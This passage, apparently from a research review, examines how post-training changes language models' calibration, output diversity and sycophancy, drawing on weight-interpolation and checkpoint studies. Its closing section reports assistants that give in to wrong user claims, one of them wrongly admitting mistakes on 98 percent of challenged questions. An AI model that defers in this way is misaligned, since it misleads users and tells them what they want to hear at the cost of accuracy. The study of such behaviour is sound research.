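Hu's team also argue that blending helps more as models get larger. In the Gemma family, the peak gain over the instruct model is 0.9 points at 4B and more than 4 at 12B and 27B. Qwen does not follow this pattern. Its peak gains are about 1.4, 5.1 and 2.8 points at 1.5B, 3B and 7B. The best λ for MMLU-Pro ranges from 0.4 for Gemma-3-12B to 0.9 for Qwen2.5-3B, so their suggested default of 0.5 is a starting point for a search.

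### What "Pareto-superior" covers

The study's title refers to a "Pareto-superior frontier". One model is Pareto-superior to another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Here the measures are accuracy and ECE on a single benchmark. The title's claim holds for Gemma-3-12B on MMLU-Pro, where every blend is more accurate and better calibrated than the instruct model. No blend is Pareto-superior to the base model, which has the lowest ECE on the path.

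The result changes once instruction-following counts too. Gemma-3-12B has its best MMLU-Pro score, 44.3 percent, at λ = 0.4, but its IFEval score there is 40.7 percent, down from the instruct model's 77.1. Its score on the hardest MATH problems also falls, from 55.8 to 38.8 percent, and a company that wanted an assistant would not accept these losses for the gain in MMLU-Pro.

No blend of any of the seven models matches its instruct parent on IFEval. Gemma-3-27B comes closest to improving without any loss. At λ = 0.9, it loses three points on IFEval and none on MATH, and gains a little on the other three benchmarks, while its MMLU-Pro ECE falls from 0.478 to 0.341. At the same λ, Qwen2.5-7B loses 15 points on IFEval, and Llama-3.1-8B falls from 73.0 to 39.2 percent.

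The study shows that a model can be less overconfident and still reach the same accuracy on knowledge tests, but it doesn't show that developers could have gotten the blend's calibration while keeping all of the instruct model's usefulness.

### The shape of the path

Every halfway blend in the table has a lower ECE than the average of its two parents' ECEs. The difference is small for Gemma-3-12B (0.265 against 0.279) and large for Qwen2.5-7B (0.148 against 0.257). The Llama blend is better calibrated than either parent.

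In Gemma-3-12B, usefulness and overconfidence increase at about the same rate. The halfway blend shows 49 percent of the gain in IFEval and 47 percent of the rise in ECE. In Qwen2.5-7B, the halfway blend shows 52 percent of the IFEval gain but only 22 percent of the rise in ECE. This resembles the favourable case in which most of the overconfidence comes late. Much of it comes in the last step before λ = 1, however, and that jump needs to be checked separately. The same blend also shows only 23 percent of the gain on MATH, so whether stopping halfway is worthwhile for Qwen depends on whether the user wants better instruction following or better mathematics.

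Theory also predicts a curve rather than a straight line. If the logits changed linearly with λ, confidence would rise quickly at first and then level off, as in the ideal case described earlier. On MMLU-Pro, the average confidence of Gemma-3-12B starts between 40 and 45 percent and ends near 93. If we treat every question as an average one with a single rival answer, the ideal formula gives about 76 percent halfway, but accuracy and ECE together show that the real figure is at most 71. For Qwen2.5-7B, the formula gives a little over 70 percent, and the real figure is at most 60.

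This calculation is rough, but Qwen's shortfall of ten points or more is too large to ignore. One likely reason is that the base and instruct models sometimes rank different answers highest, so their logits partly cancel and the blend gives no answer a high probability. Another is that blending weights is not equivalent to blending logits. Mixing the logits of the same pairs of models would show which reason matters more, because it would keep the first effect and remove the second.

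Beyond λ = 1, the ECE of Gemma-3-12B on MMLU-Pro keeps rising, from 0.533 to 0.672 at λ = 2. Hu and colleagues describe the model in this range as increasingly overconfident, which is true in the sense that the gap between its confidence and its accuracy grows. But confidence must also fall, and the gap grows because accuracy falls faster. At λ = 2 accuracy is 11.6 percent, so average confidence can be at most 79 percent, down from about 93 percent at λ = 1.

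### Is a flat minimum the reason?

Hu's team explain their results using the sharp minimum mentioned earlier, where small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply. They suggest that blending moves a model back to a flatter region, and they cite earlier work linking flat regions with better calibration and better performance on new data. They also compare blending to Bayesian model averaging, which combines the predictions of many plausible models instead of relying on one.

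The explanation is plausible, but it has neither a formal theory nor a reported measurement of sharpness to support it. Sharpness could be measured by adding small random changes to the weights at each λ and recording how much the loss rises.

The gains in accuracy may have a simpler explanation that does not involve the loss surface. Two models that make partly different mistakes often do better when combined, because each corrects some of the other's errors. Lin and colleagues made a similar argument about combining two versions of the same features. Logit mixing would help to decide between the two explanations. It leaves both models' weights unchanged, so if it produced the same gains in accuracy and ECE, a move to a flatter region of the loss surface could not have caused them.

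### Which stage does the damage?

The evidence on individual stages comes from comparing checkpoints and from training the same model in different ways.

The earliest detailed study, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), attributed the loss of calibration to supervised fine-tuning. Zhu, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on example answers and tested it on next-word prediction, facts from Wikipedia and multiple-choice questions. Calibration generally got worse, especially with longer training. The harm was greatest when they trained all the weights on Alpaca, a collection of answers written by an OpenAI model. Using answers written by volunteers reduced the harm, as did training with LoRA. Applying RLHF to the Alpaca model afterwards barely changed its ECE.

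This last result is weak evidence that preference tuning is harmless. The RLHF stage reused Alpaca data and trained through LoRA, which the same experiments had shown to limit damage. It also started from a model whose calibration was already poor.

Xiao and colleagues later found more harm, measuring ECEs of 0.142 to 0.201 in four open models that they describe as preference-tuned. They attribute this to preference collapse, in which the tuned model favours the preferred answer more strongly than the human judges did. They argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice exams, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct.

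The study's figures are not typical, because the researchers chose the four models partly for their notably poor calibration. One of the four, Vicuna-7B, is also probably misclassified. The researchers class it as an RLHF model, but their appendix describes it as Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 125,000 user-shared conversations, which is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Its ECE of 0.142 would then count as evidence against SFT.

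Leng and colleagues studied stated confidence and found a mechanism specific to preference tuning. They gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a high confidence score attached and one with a low score. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even when human judges had rejected the answer. A language model trained on such rewards learns to give high confidence scores. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, models tuned with PPO or DPO gave high scores more often than the SFT models they came from.

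Even so, ECE often fell. For Llama3-8B, it was lower after PPO in nine of twelve comparisons, although the paper's text describes a general decline in calibration. For Mistral-7B answering directly, it changed by less than 0.02. ECE can fall because accuracy rises, as it did when Llama3-8B reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems. The SFT version's average confidence was already about 98 percent, but only 55 percent of its answers were correct. PPO raised accuracy to 74 percent, which lowered ECE from 0.437 to 0.257. The reward models' bias toward high confidence is real, but in this case confidence was already too high to rise much further.

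Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed stage-by-stage evidence in *The Alignment Paradox*. They asked the four successive checkpoints of Tülu 3, an open version of Llama-3.1-8B, 22,267 factual questions and counted the answers with at least 95 percent confidence. The last column of the table is derived from their figures.

| Checkpoint | Near-certain and correct (% of all questions) | Near-certain and wrong (number) | Share of near-certain answers that are wrong |
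|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5 | 63 | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.3 | 258 | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3 | 621 | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 24.6 | 852 | 13% |

A well-calibrated model would be wrong in at most 5 percent of these answers. The base model meets that standard, and each later checkpoint is further from it. The number of near-certain errors grows more than thirteenfold, but the error rate only roughly triples because the model also becomes near-certain about many more correct answers. DPO adds the most near-certain errors (363), followed by the final stage (231) and SFT (195).

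The order of the stages is more reliable than the exact numbers, because the paper's results are not all consistent. In its main comparison, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B answers 55 percent of the questions correctly and the instruct version 46 percent, but in a breakdown by dataset, the instruct version is more accurate on both datasets.

The same paper shows that the prompt has a large effect. The instruct version of Llama-3-8B made 637 near-certain errors when the question came in its chat format and 108 when it came as plain text. Its base model made 18. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the weights, but in this test removing the chat format eliminated 85 percent of it. Removing the format eliminated about half of the increase for the Mistral model and about two thirds for the Qwen model. The comparison with the base models is still not perfectly matched, because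 they saw two worked examples that the plain prompt left out.

A further experiment in that paper gives better evidence about whether preference tuning causes overconfidence. Starting from one Mistral-7B model, the researchers ran DPO repeatedly over the same 3,000 pairs of answers. Near-certain errors rose from 7.25 percent of all answers at the start to 7.32 percent after one pass, 9.19 percent after three and 10.82 percent after eight. Preference tuning can therefore cause overconfidence by itself, but a small amount of tuning may have little visible effect on a model that is already overconfident. That would explain why the RLHF stage of 2023 seemed to have no effect. When the researchers changed the objective to limit how far DPO could widen the gap between the two leading logits, the model made 35 percent fewer near-certain errors after eight passes than with ordinary DPO.

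Two other papers from 2026 compare training methods, and in both, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gave the best calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO on Qwen3-4B, using identical data. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, and the other two made calibration worse. The DPO pairs were artificial, with a random wrong label or an empty string as the rejected answer, so the experiment tests the objective more than human preferences. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compares SFT with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO improved accuracy more but left the model overconfident, while SFT gave much better calibration, even on unfamiliar kinds of data.

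These results seem to contradict the finding that SFT damages calibration, but the training data differ. Here SFT used the correct answers to the kind of question on the test. Suppose a model cannot tell apart a group of questions for which answer A is correct 70 percent of the time, and it gives A the probability p. SFT maximises the average log-probability of the correct answer:

0.7 · log p + 0.3 · log(1 − p)

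This is highest at p = 0.7, which is perfect calibration. Reinforcement learning that pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one maximises the average reward instead:

0.7 · p + 0.3 · (1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

This keeps rising until p = 1, so the reward always pushes toward certainty, although a KL penalty stops the training short of it. SFT on general conversations has neither property. It teaches the model to give one fluent answer in the style of the training examples, with no information about how often the model would be right.

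SFT on conversations often starts the damage to calibration, and preference tuning and reinforcement learning on checkable answers can each add to it, by amounts that depend on the data and the length of training. A researcher could measure preference tuning's share directly by interpolating between the Tülu 3 checkpoints from just before and just after DPO and recording ECE at each λ.

### Temperature scaling and what the model still knows

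The standard repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling. It divides every logit by the same positive number T before turning the logits into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Researchers choose the T that gives the lowest ECE on a set of questions with known answers. A T above 1 makes the model less confident. In the earlier example, doubling the logits raised the probability of Canberra from 67 to 87 percent, and T = 2 would bring it back to 67. Dividing the logits by a positive number never changes which one is largest, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same.

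On questions like those used to choose T, Xiao and colleagues found that scaling lowered ECE from 0.201 to 0.080 for their DPO-tuned Mistral-7B and from 0.195 to 0.113 for the Tülu model. The same T helped less on a separate science exam, where Mistral's ECE fell only from 0.132 to 0.099. For the Tülu model, further training on 3,000 exam questions with correct answers worked better than scaling, lowering ECE to 0.024.

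Temperature scaling fails when a model is wrong most of the time. In a yes-or-no judgement, even a very large T can only lower confidence to 50 percent, which is still too high if the model is right in one case out of nine. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-7B rated the emotional intensity of texts, and one measure of its confidence had an ECE of 0.819. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.391, while Platt scaling, which can also shift all the confidences up or down, reduced it to 0.007.

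Hu and colleagues point out that blending, unlike temperature scaling, can raise accuracy. It also needs no labelled questions, unless the user wants to search for the best λ. But they do not report the ECE of their instruct models after temperature scaling, so it is unclear from their study which method calibrates better. A user who only wants reliable probabilities for multiple-choice answers can rescale those probabilities without changing how the model generates text, which keeps the instruct model's full ability to follow instructions.

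If dividing a model's logits by a single temperature T removes most of its ECE, most of the error was in the size of the logits, not their order. Rescaling does not change how the tuned model ranks the options, so its high ECE is not evidence that it has forgotten the answers. Tuning may still have changed the ranking, which would show up as lower accuracy. It may also have made the model equally confident in its right and wrong answers, which no choice of T can fix.

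Huang and colleagues found some evidence of this second kind of loss. They sampled several answers to each question and used the disagreement among them to detect errors. They scored the method by how often it rated a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. The method scored 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on instruct models, which tended to repeat the same wrong answer.

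The information may still survive inside the model. The same researchers trained simple classifiers on a Mistral model's internal activations to separate its confident right answers from its confident wrong ones. Using one of the last layers, the classifiers scored 0.81 before ten passes of DPO and 0.80 after. The starting model is labeled "base", but it had probably already been through some post-training, because the classifiers needed 2,000 near-certain errors and the base Mistral-7B made only 97 in the main test. The result suggests that the extra DPO did not erase the distinction, but it does not show what any earlier post-training did.

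If post-training had only multiplied the logits by a constant, blending the logits would only change the temperature, and accuracy would be the same all along the path. Instead, Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro rises from 42.4 percent to 44.3 and then falls to 39.8, so post-training also changed which answers the model ranked highest. Fitting a separate temperature to each blend would help separate this effect from the change in scale, since any remaining calibration error would have a cause other than the overall size of the logits.

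## What interpolation shows about output diversity

A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will give that answer almost every time, so the same change in probabilities can reduce both calibration and diversity.

Interpolation evidence is more limited for diversity than for calibration. One study blends two SFT checkpoints, with no preference tuning between them. Another reports one curve for one model. Most of the evidence about which training stage causes the loss of diversity comes from comparing checkpoints rather than interpolating between them.

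### Measuring how much answers differ

Suppose a model writes three openings for a story about friendship:

- A young fox learned to share his berries.
- Once there lived a small red cub who found that giving away fruit made him happy.
- Deep in the woods, a vixen's son offered half his supper to a hungry neighbour.

All three openings begin the same story, though they share hardly any words. "The fox forgave the hunter", "The fox robbed the hunter" and "The fox married the hunter" share most of their words but lead to three different stories.

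The simplest measure of diversity counts distinct word sequences. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) counts the distinct sequences of one to five tokens in a set of answers and divides by the number that random draws from the vocabulary would produce, so that long answers gain no advantage. The first set of openings would score higher on this measure than the second.

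Semantic diversity is meant to measure how much answers differ in meaning instead. A separate network turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Semantic diversity is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers.

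The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. Researchers arrange the similarities of K answers in a K × K table, divide every entry by K and compute the table's eigenvalues μᵢ, which sum to one:

Vendi score = exp( −Σᵢ μᵢ log μᵢ )

The score ranges from 1 for sixteen identical answers to 16 for sixteen unrelated ones. Two answers with a similarity of 0.9 give eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.05, so they count as 1.22 answers. Because the score is computed from the embedding similarities, agreement between the two measures is not independent confirmation.

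Where answers can be right or wrong, researchers also use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability ρ, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)^k

A model with a 20 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will solve it within four attempts 59 percent of the time. Pass@k depends on accuracy as well as variety, and it does not measure whether a model reaches the same correct answer in different ways.

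### Why maximising reward narrows the output

The exact solution of the RLHF objective can turn small differences in reward into large differences in probability, which makes repeated answers more alike. For example, if the reference model writes each of two stories half the time, and their rewards are 2.0 and 2.2, the tuned model with β = 0.1 writes the higher-reward story 88 percent of the time. The chance that two requests return the same story therefore rises from 50 to 79 percent.

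If two answers earn exactly the same reward, the exact solution keeps their relative proportions the same. Dang and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified setting in which a model chooses among a few fixed answers, several of them equally good. When a basic reinforcement learning algorithm with a KL penalty converges, the good answers have the same relative proportions as at the start. The penalty therefore preserves the starting model's variety among good answers, but training cannot add to it. Dang and colleagues also prove that without the penalty, the model eventually settles on one good answer and drops the rest.

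Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why training widens the gap in probability between equally good answers. The push that training gives an answer is its probability times its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the current average. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 50 percent of the time, another correct answer 30 percent of the time, and a wrong answer 20 percent of the time. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.8 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. The more common one gets a push of 0.10 and the other gets 0.06, so the gap between them grows even though they are equally good.

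They also trained models on a small grid with four equally good regions. Models trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO put most of their probability on one region, even with a bonus for exploration. When they divided each reward by how often the model already reached that outcome, the trained model covered all four regions.

Sinha and colleagues say that a KL penalty opposes this pressure but does not remove it. This is compatible with Dang's proof, because the penalty and the pressure can balance, and when rewards are equal they balance at the starting proportions.

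Human judgements may add a pressure of their own. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite evidence that annotators favour answers to which base models give a high probability, even among equally correct ones. A simple way to write this is to add α · log π_ref(y) to the reward. The exact solution then becomes

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp( q(x, y) / β )

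where q is the quality of the answer apart from its familiarity. Two equally good answers that start at 60 and 40 percent end at 69 and 31 if α = β, and at 77 and 23 if α is twice β. So a preference for the familiar can narrow the output even when the KL penalty works perfectly.

### Blending early and late SFT checkpoints

Experiments in mathematics show most clearly that blending can restore diversity. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, on 30,000 rephrased problems with worked solutions for ten epochs (complete passes through the data). They then sampled 100 solutions to each test problem. Pass@1 improved throughout training, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier and then declined. The later models increasingly repeated the same answer to each problem, and even the same sequence of calculations.

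They then averaged the weights from the last checkpoint with those from the first epoch (λ = 0.5). The blend almost completely recovered pass@k and also improved pass@1. They also had the final Gemma model and its blend each generate many solutions to the problems in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and chose among the solutions by majority vote or with a scoring model. The blend did 5 to 7 percent better, and its lead grew as the number of solutions increased.

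Dang and colleagues explain the decline in pass@k by separating the average error from its spread across problems. For example, on a test with two questions, model A might succeed on half its attempts at each, while model B always succeeds at the first and succeeds on a fifth of its attempts at the second. With one attempt per question, B has the higher expected score, 60 percent to A's 50. With four attempts, A reaches 94 percent and B only 80, because extra attempts at the first question can't raise B's score.

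For two attempts, average pass@k is exactly one minus the sum of the squared average error and the variance of ρ across questions. For more attempts, the same two quantities set an upper limit:

average pass@k ≤ 1 − [ (average error)² + variance of ρ ]^(k/2)

Dang and colleagues call the average error "bias". Longer SFT lowered the bias but raised the variance, because the model became almost always right on some problems and almost always wrong on others. Raising the sampling temperature lowered the variance but raised the bias, while blending lowered both. The higher temperatures they tried raised pass@k, but no SFT checkpoint matched the final blend.

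Some of the lost variety comes from how answers are sampled. One of the small models solved 57 percent of school mathematics problems within two attempts under ordinary sampling. Submitting its two most probable final answers instead would have solved 76 percent. The correct answer was often the second most probable, but independent sampling kept producing the most probable one.

The effect was weaker in a larger model. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 114,000 reasoning examples, pass@k on competition problems never fell, though its growth slowed. Blending the checkpoints from the third and fifth epochs still improved both pass@1 and pass@k, but that test had only 30 problems.

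All of this evidence is about SFT. The models learned to imitate worked solutions, and the training between the two blended checkpoints used no preference judgements. The study shows that interpolation can recover diversity and that models can lose diversity without preference tuning.

### The NoveltyBench curve

Hu and colleagues tested blends of the base and instruct versions of Gemma-3-12B on a selection of open-ended prompts from NoveltyBench, a benchmark for varied and original answers. They plotted the average number of distinct ideas against utility, a score that combines novelty and quality. The base model's answers were diffuse and the instruct model's were repetitive. The researchers report that a blend between the two had both high utility and high diversity.

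This is the most direct result on diversity from interpolating between a base model and its released version, but it covers one model and appears only as a plot. The two axes also overlap because utility already rewards novelty, so a blend with more distinct ideas can gain utility even if no single answer is better. Plotting distinct ideas against quality alone would be a cleaner test.

Hu and colleagues also cite the curve as evidence that temperature scaling cannot improve open-ended writing in the same way. The curve contains only blends, so it can't show whether that is true. Plotting the instruct model at several temperatures on the same axes would show whether blending offers anything that a change in sampling does not. Dang and colleagues made that comparison for mathematics, but they interpolated between SFT checkpoints.

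### Where Olmo 3 loses its diversity

Earlier studies attributed the loss of diversity to DPO in storytelling, reward training in creative tasks and SFT in reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues compared the training stages within one model family. They took 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions.

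Olmo 3 has two main lines. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but on different data. The table gives each change in semantic diversity as a percentage of the base model's level.

| Line and task | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, average of 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
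| Instruct, average of 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Instruct, stories | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |
| Instruct, news summaries (XSum) | −37 | −44 | 0 | 18% |
| Instruct, school mathematics (GSM8K) | −39 | +21 | −37 | 45% |

DPO removed little diversity from the Think line and much more from the Instruct line, though both ended at almost the same level. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO had little diversity left to remove from Think. The Think SFT data, about 2.3 million reasoning examples, came from two other models, and imitating them had already made Think's answers very similar to one another. The Instruct data came from more sources.

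Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. That Think model retained 38 percent of the base model's diversity, and Instruct's SFT raised this to 62 percent. The −38 in the table is therefore the net result of a large loss and a partial recovery. The DPO data also differed, since Instruct's included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. The comparison shows that the effect of DPO varies with its setting, but not which difference matters most.

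The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On school mathematics, DPO increased the Instruct model's diversity, and reinforcement learning then removed more than DPO had added. On stories, where users are most likely to want variety, SFT caused most of the loss of diversity in both lines.

Diversity of wording and diversity of meaning often moved in opposite directions. On story prompts, the final Think model's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the rise may come from base models repeating themselves within a long text. Even so, a researcher who counted only distinct word sequences would have concluded that post-training made the stories more varied.

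Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0 with a stricter cut-off for unlikely tokens. At 0.6, the base model's semantic diversity was 11 percent lower on average than at the recommended setting, so the measured losses would have been somewhat larger if the base model had used that setting. The researchers tried a second temperature only for the base model, so their results don't show how much diversity a higher temperature would restore in the tuned models.

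They also tested making the Think models answer without reasoning. They conclude that this recovers no diversity on any task, but in their own results it roughly doubled the final Think model's semantic diversity on all three summary tasks. On Reddit posts, diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got worse. On one set of news articles, the share that a judge preferred to the reference summary fell from 98 to 50 percent. Some of the recovered diversity may therefore come from bad summaries.

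Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model retained 93 percent of its diversity, even though the training had no KL penalty and the proofs described earlier predict eventual collapse without one. Diversity probably survived because the training changed little. These models scored between 50 and 61 percent on school mathematics, compared with 56 for the base model, 80 for Instruct and 93 for Think. Judges preferred their stories to the base model's only about half of the time. The 93 percent figure therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning would still preserve diversity if it improved a model as much as the full sequence of stages did.

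### Removing wrong answers and narrowing right ones

Some loss of diversity is an improvement. If a base model gives eight different wrong answers to a sum and the tuned model gives none of them, the tuned model's answers are less diverse but more accurate.

On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separate this effect from narrowing among correct answers. They measure semantic diversity over all 16 answers and again over only the correct ones. On school mathematics, diversity over all answers is 0.172 for the base model and 0.078 for the final Instruct model, a drop of 0.094. Among correct answers, it falls from 0.135 to 0.074, a drop of 0.061, so about 65 percent of the loss remains after removing the wrong answers.

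They summarize this share as 83 percent for following instructions, 57 to 64 percent for mathematics, 38 percent for MBPP (a set of short programming problems) and under 10 percent for HumanEval, another programming test. The same calculation on their published values for the final models gives higher shares for most tasks, including more than 60 percent for MBPP. Instruction-following has the highest share and HumanEval the lowest in both sets of figures, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

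The HumanEval result is the least reliable, because the paper lists the base model's accuracy as 1.6 percent in one table and 18 percent in another. The measure also has a selection effect, because it includes only prompts with at least two correct answers. A weak model's score therefore comes from fewer, probably easier prompts. Comparing models only on prompts that both can solve would remove this effect.

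Diversity among correct answers has practical value in mathematics. On one set of algebra problems, two of the Olmo models were each about 49 percent accurate, but one had twice as much diversity among its correct answers. A majority vote over 16 answers raised the more diverse model's accuracy by 15 points and the other's by 7. On school mathematics, voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56 to 80 percent but the Think model's by only 0.4 points, because the Think model's 16 answers were nearly identical and already mostly correct.

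Stories and contested questions have no answer key, so this method can't separate the removal of bad outputs from the loss of good ones. A judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in more than 97 percent of comparisons, while the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6 out of 16. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many stories someone wants.

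### Why the target matters

Supervised fine-tuning can narrow the range of a model's output even without preference data. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) asked models for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and had another model label features such as the location, genre and main character's name. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruct models wrote less varied ones. Asking for several different stories at once helped but did not close the gap. When the researchers trained models with supervised fine-tuning alone, adding more examples reduced diversity further. They suggest that larger models, and models trained for longer, fit the examples more closely and so also learn their narrow range of subjects.

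Skobelev and colleagues found that more SFT data can also correct a model's diversity, if the data have the right amount of diversity. They compare the model with a chosen human population by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If a population splits evenly between two answers, two people's answers match 50 percent of the time. If a model gives one of those answers 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, two of its answers match 82 percent of the time. Dividing the model's probability by the population's gives a ratio of 1.64. The model is too uniform for that population if the ratio is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1.

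They tested four instruct models from the Gemma and Qwen families. On survey questions, three were too uniform. On programming problems, they compared the structure of each model's programs with that of human submissions that an automatic checker had accepted. Both Gemma models were too uniform, but both Qwen models were too varied. Post-training therefore doesn't always leave a model with less variety than its users need.

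The Olmo study helps to explain a complication in the programming result. The human solutions were all correct, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Wrong programs can add variety, so some of the Qwen models' excess variety may come from errors. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four models closer to the human level, whether they started above or below it. On the surveys, about 3,000 human answers were enough to bring every model's median ratio within 10 percent of 1.

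These results are consistent with those of Springer and colleagues. SFT moves a model's diversity towards that of its training data, which is low when a few models generated the examples and higher when many people wrote them. A base model's diversity is therefore a poor standard for a tuned model. Some of that diversity is error, and the right amount of the rest depends on the task.

### What a base-to-release curve can attribute to preferences

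Preference tuning alone can make output less diverse. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Robert Kirk and others that found RLHF reduced the diversity of summaries but found no meaningful difference for instruction-following. The Instruct line of Olmo 3 also lost 23 points during DPO. But a curve from a base model to its released version cannot measure how much preference tuning contributes.

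The released models in the two Olmo lines have lost similar shares of the base model's semantic diversity (62 and 66 percent), even though DPO removed 4 points in one line and 23 in the other. Comparing the endpoints therefore does not show how much each training stage contributed. Blending does not separate the stages either, because λ scales all of their weight changes together. Even a steep fall in diversity near λ = 1 would not show that the last training stage caused it, since the last tenth of the path contains a tenth of every stage's change.

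A base-to-release curve can still show users choosing a model what they need to know, whether some blend is more varied than the release and nearly as useful. To isolate the effect of preference tuning, a researcher could blend Olmo 3's checkpoints from just before and just after DPO, as suggested earlier for Tülu 3. The Instruct line's news summaries would be a good place to start, because DPO removed 44 points of diversity there. School mathematics would be a useful contrast, because DPO added 21 points and an answer key lets the researcher track correct answers separately at every λ.

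## What base-model comparisons show about sycophancy

The studies discussed here compare sycophancy in base and tuned models, or between one training stage and the next. These comparisons can show at which stage sycophancy appears, but not how it changes with λ, because none of the studies measures it along a path of blended weights.

### Two ways of giving in

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) defines sycophancy as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. A model should agree with a user who is right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement, where the user's claim needed a correction or a qualification.

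A model can give in to a wrong claim before or after it answers. It defers to a claim in the prompt if the user writes "I think the answer is B" above a question and the model picks B when it would otherwise have picked C. It capitulates in conversation if it answers C, the user replies "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", and it drops C.

Sharma's team found sycophancy in five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the assistants' accuracy fell by up to 27 percent, even if the user admitted to being unsure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98 percent of questions when users challenged its answers. All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so these tests could not show whether base models do the same.

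### The dispute over the cause

Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that in Google's PaLM models, agreement on questions with no correct answer grew with both model size and instruction tuning. But a 2023 rerun of one of Perez's tests found little or no sycophancy in OpenAI's base models, and clear agreement only in later instruction-tuned ones. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that much of the disagreement between studies comes from measuring different behaviours. That can't be the whole explanation, because Perez and the rerun used the same test on different companies' models.

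Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause of sycophancy in human judgements. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public set of Anthropic's preference data, on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user. They then used a statistical model to predict from these features which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also rewarded truthfulness. When the researchers optimized answers against the preference model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

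Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the check on more data. In HH-RLHF, annotators preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, a lead of 10.6 points. The lead was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects judgements in five countries. Much of the lead came from cases where the user was right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

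Human preference for agreement is therefore weaker and less uniform than people usually assume when explaining sycophancy. Even a weak preference can matter, though, because small differences in reward produce large differences in behaviour when the KL penalty is low.

### Gap, push and flip

Most studies count how often a suggestion changes a model's answer. Yao and colleagues point out that this rate depends on how strongly the suggestion moves the model and how strongly the model favored its answer beforehand. They separated the two in 13 checkpoints from five lineages: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, which starts from the Llama 3.1 base model, have a checkpoint for every training stage, while the other three have only a base and an instruct version.

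The questions came from four multiple-choice datasets, including 20 from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Each question appeared once without any suggestion and then with sentences that named one of its options. The 40 sentences varied in who made the claim, how reliable that person was and how firmly they spoke. The researchers read the model's probabilities for the option letters just before it answered.

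Let â be the model's own answer to the plain question and x the option that the suggestion s names. Then

gap₀ = log p₀(â) − log p₀(x)

gap(s) = log p(â | s) − log p(x | s)

push = gap₀ − gap(s)

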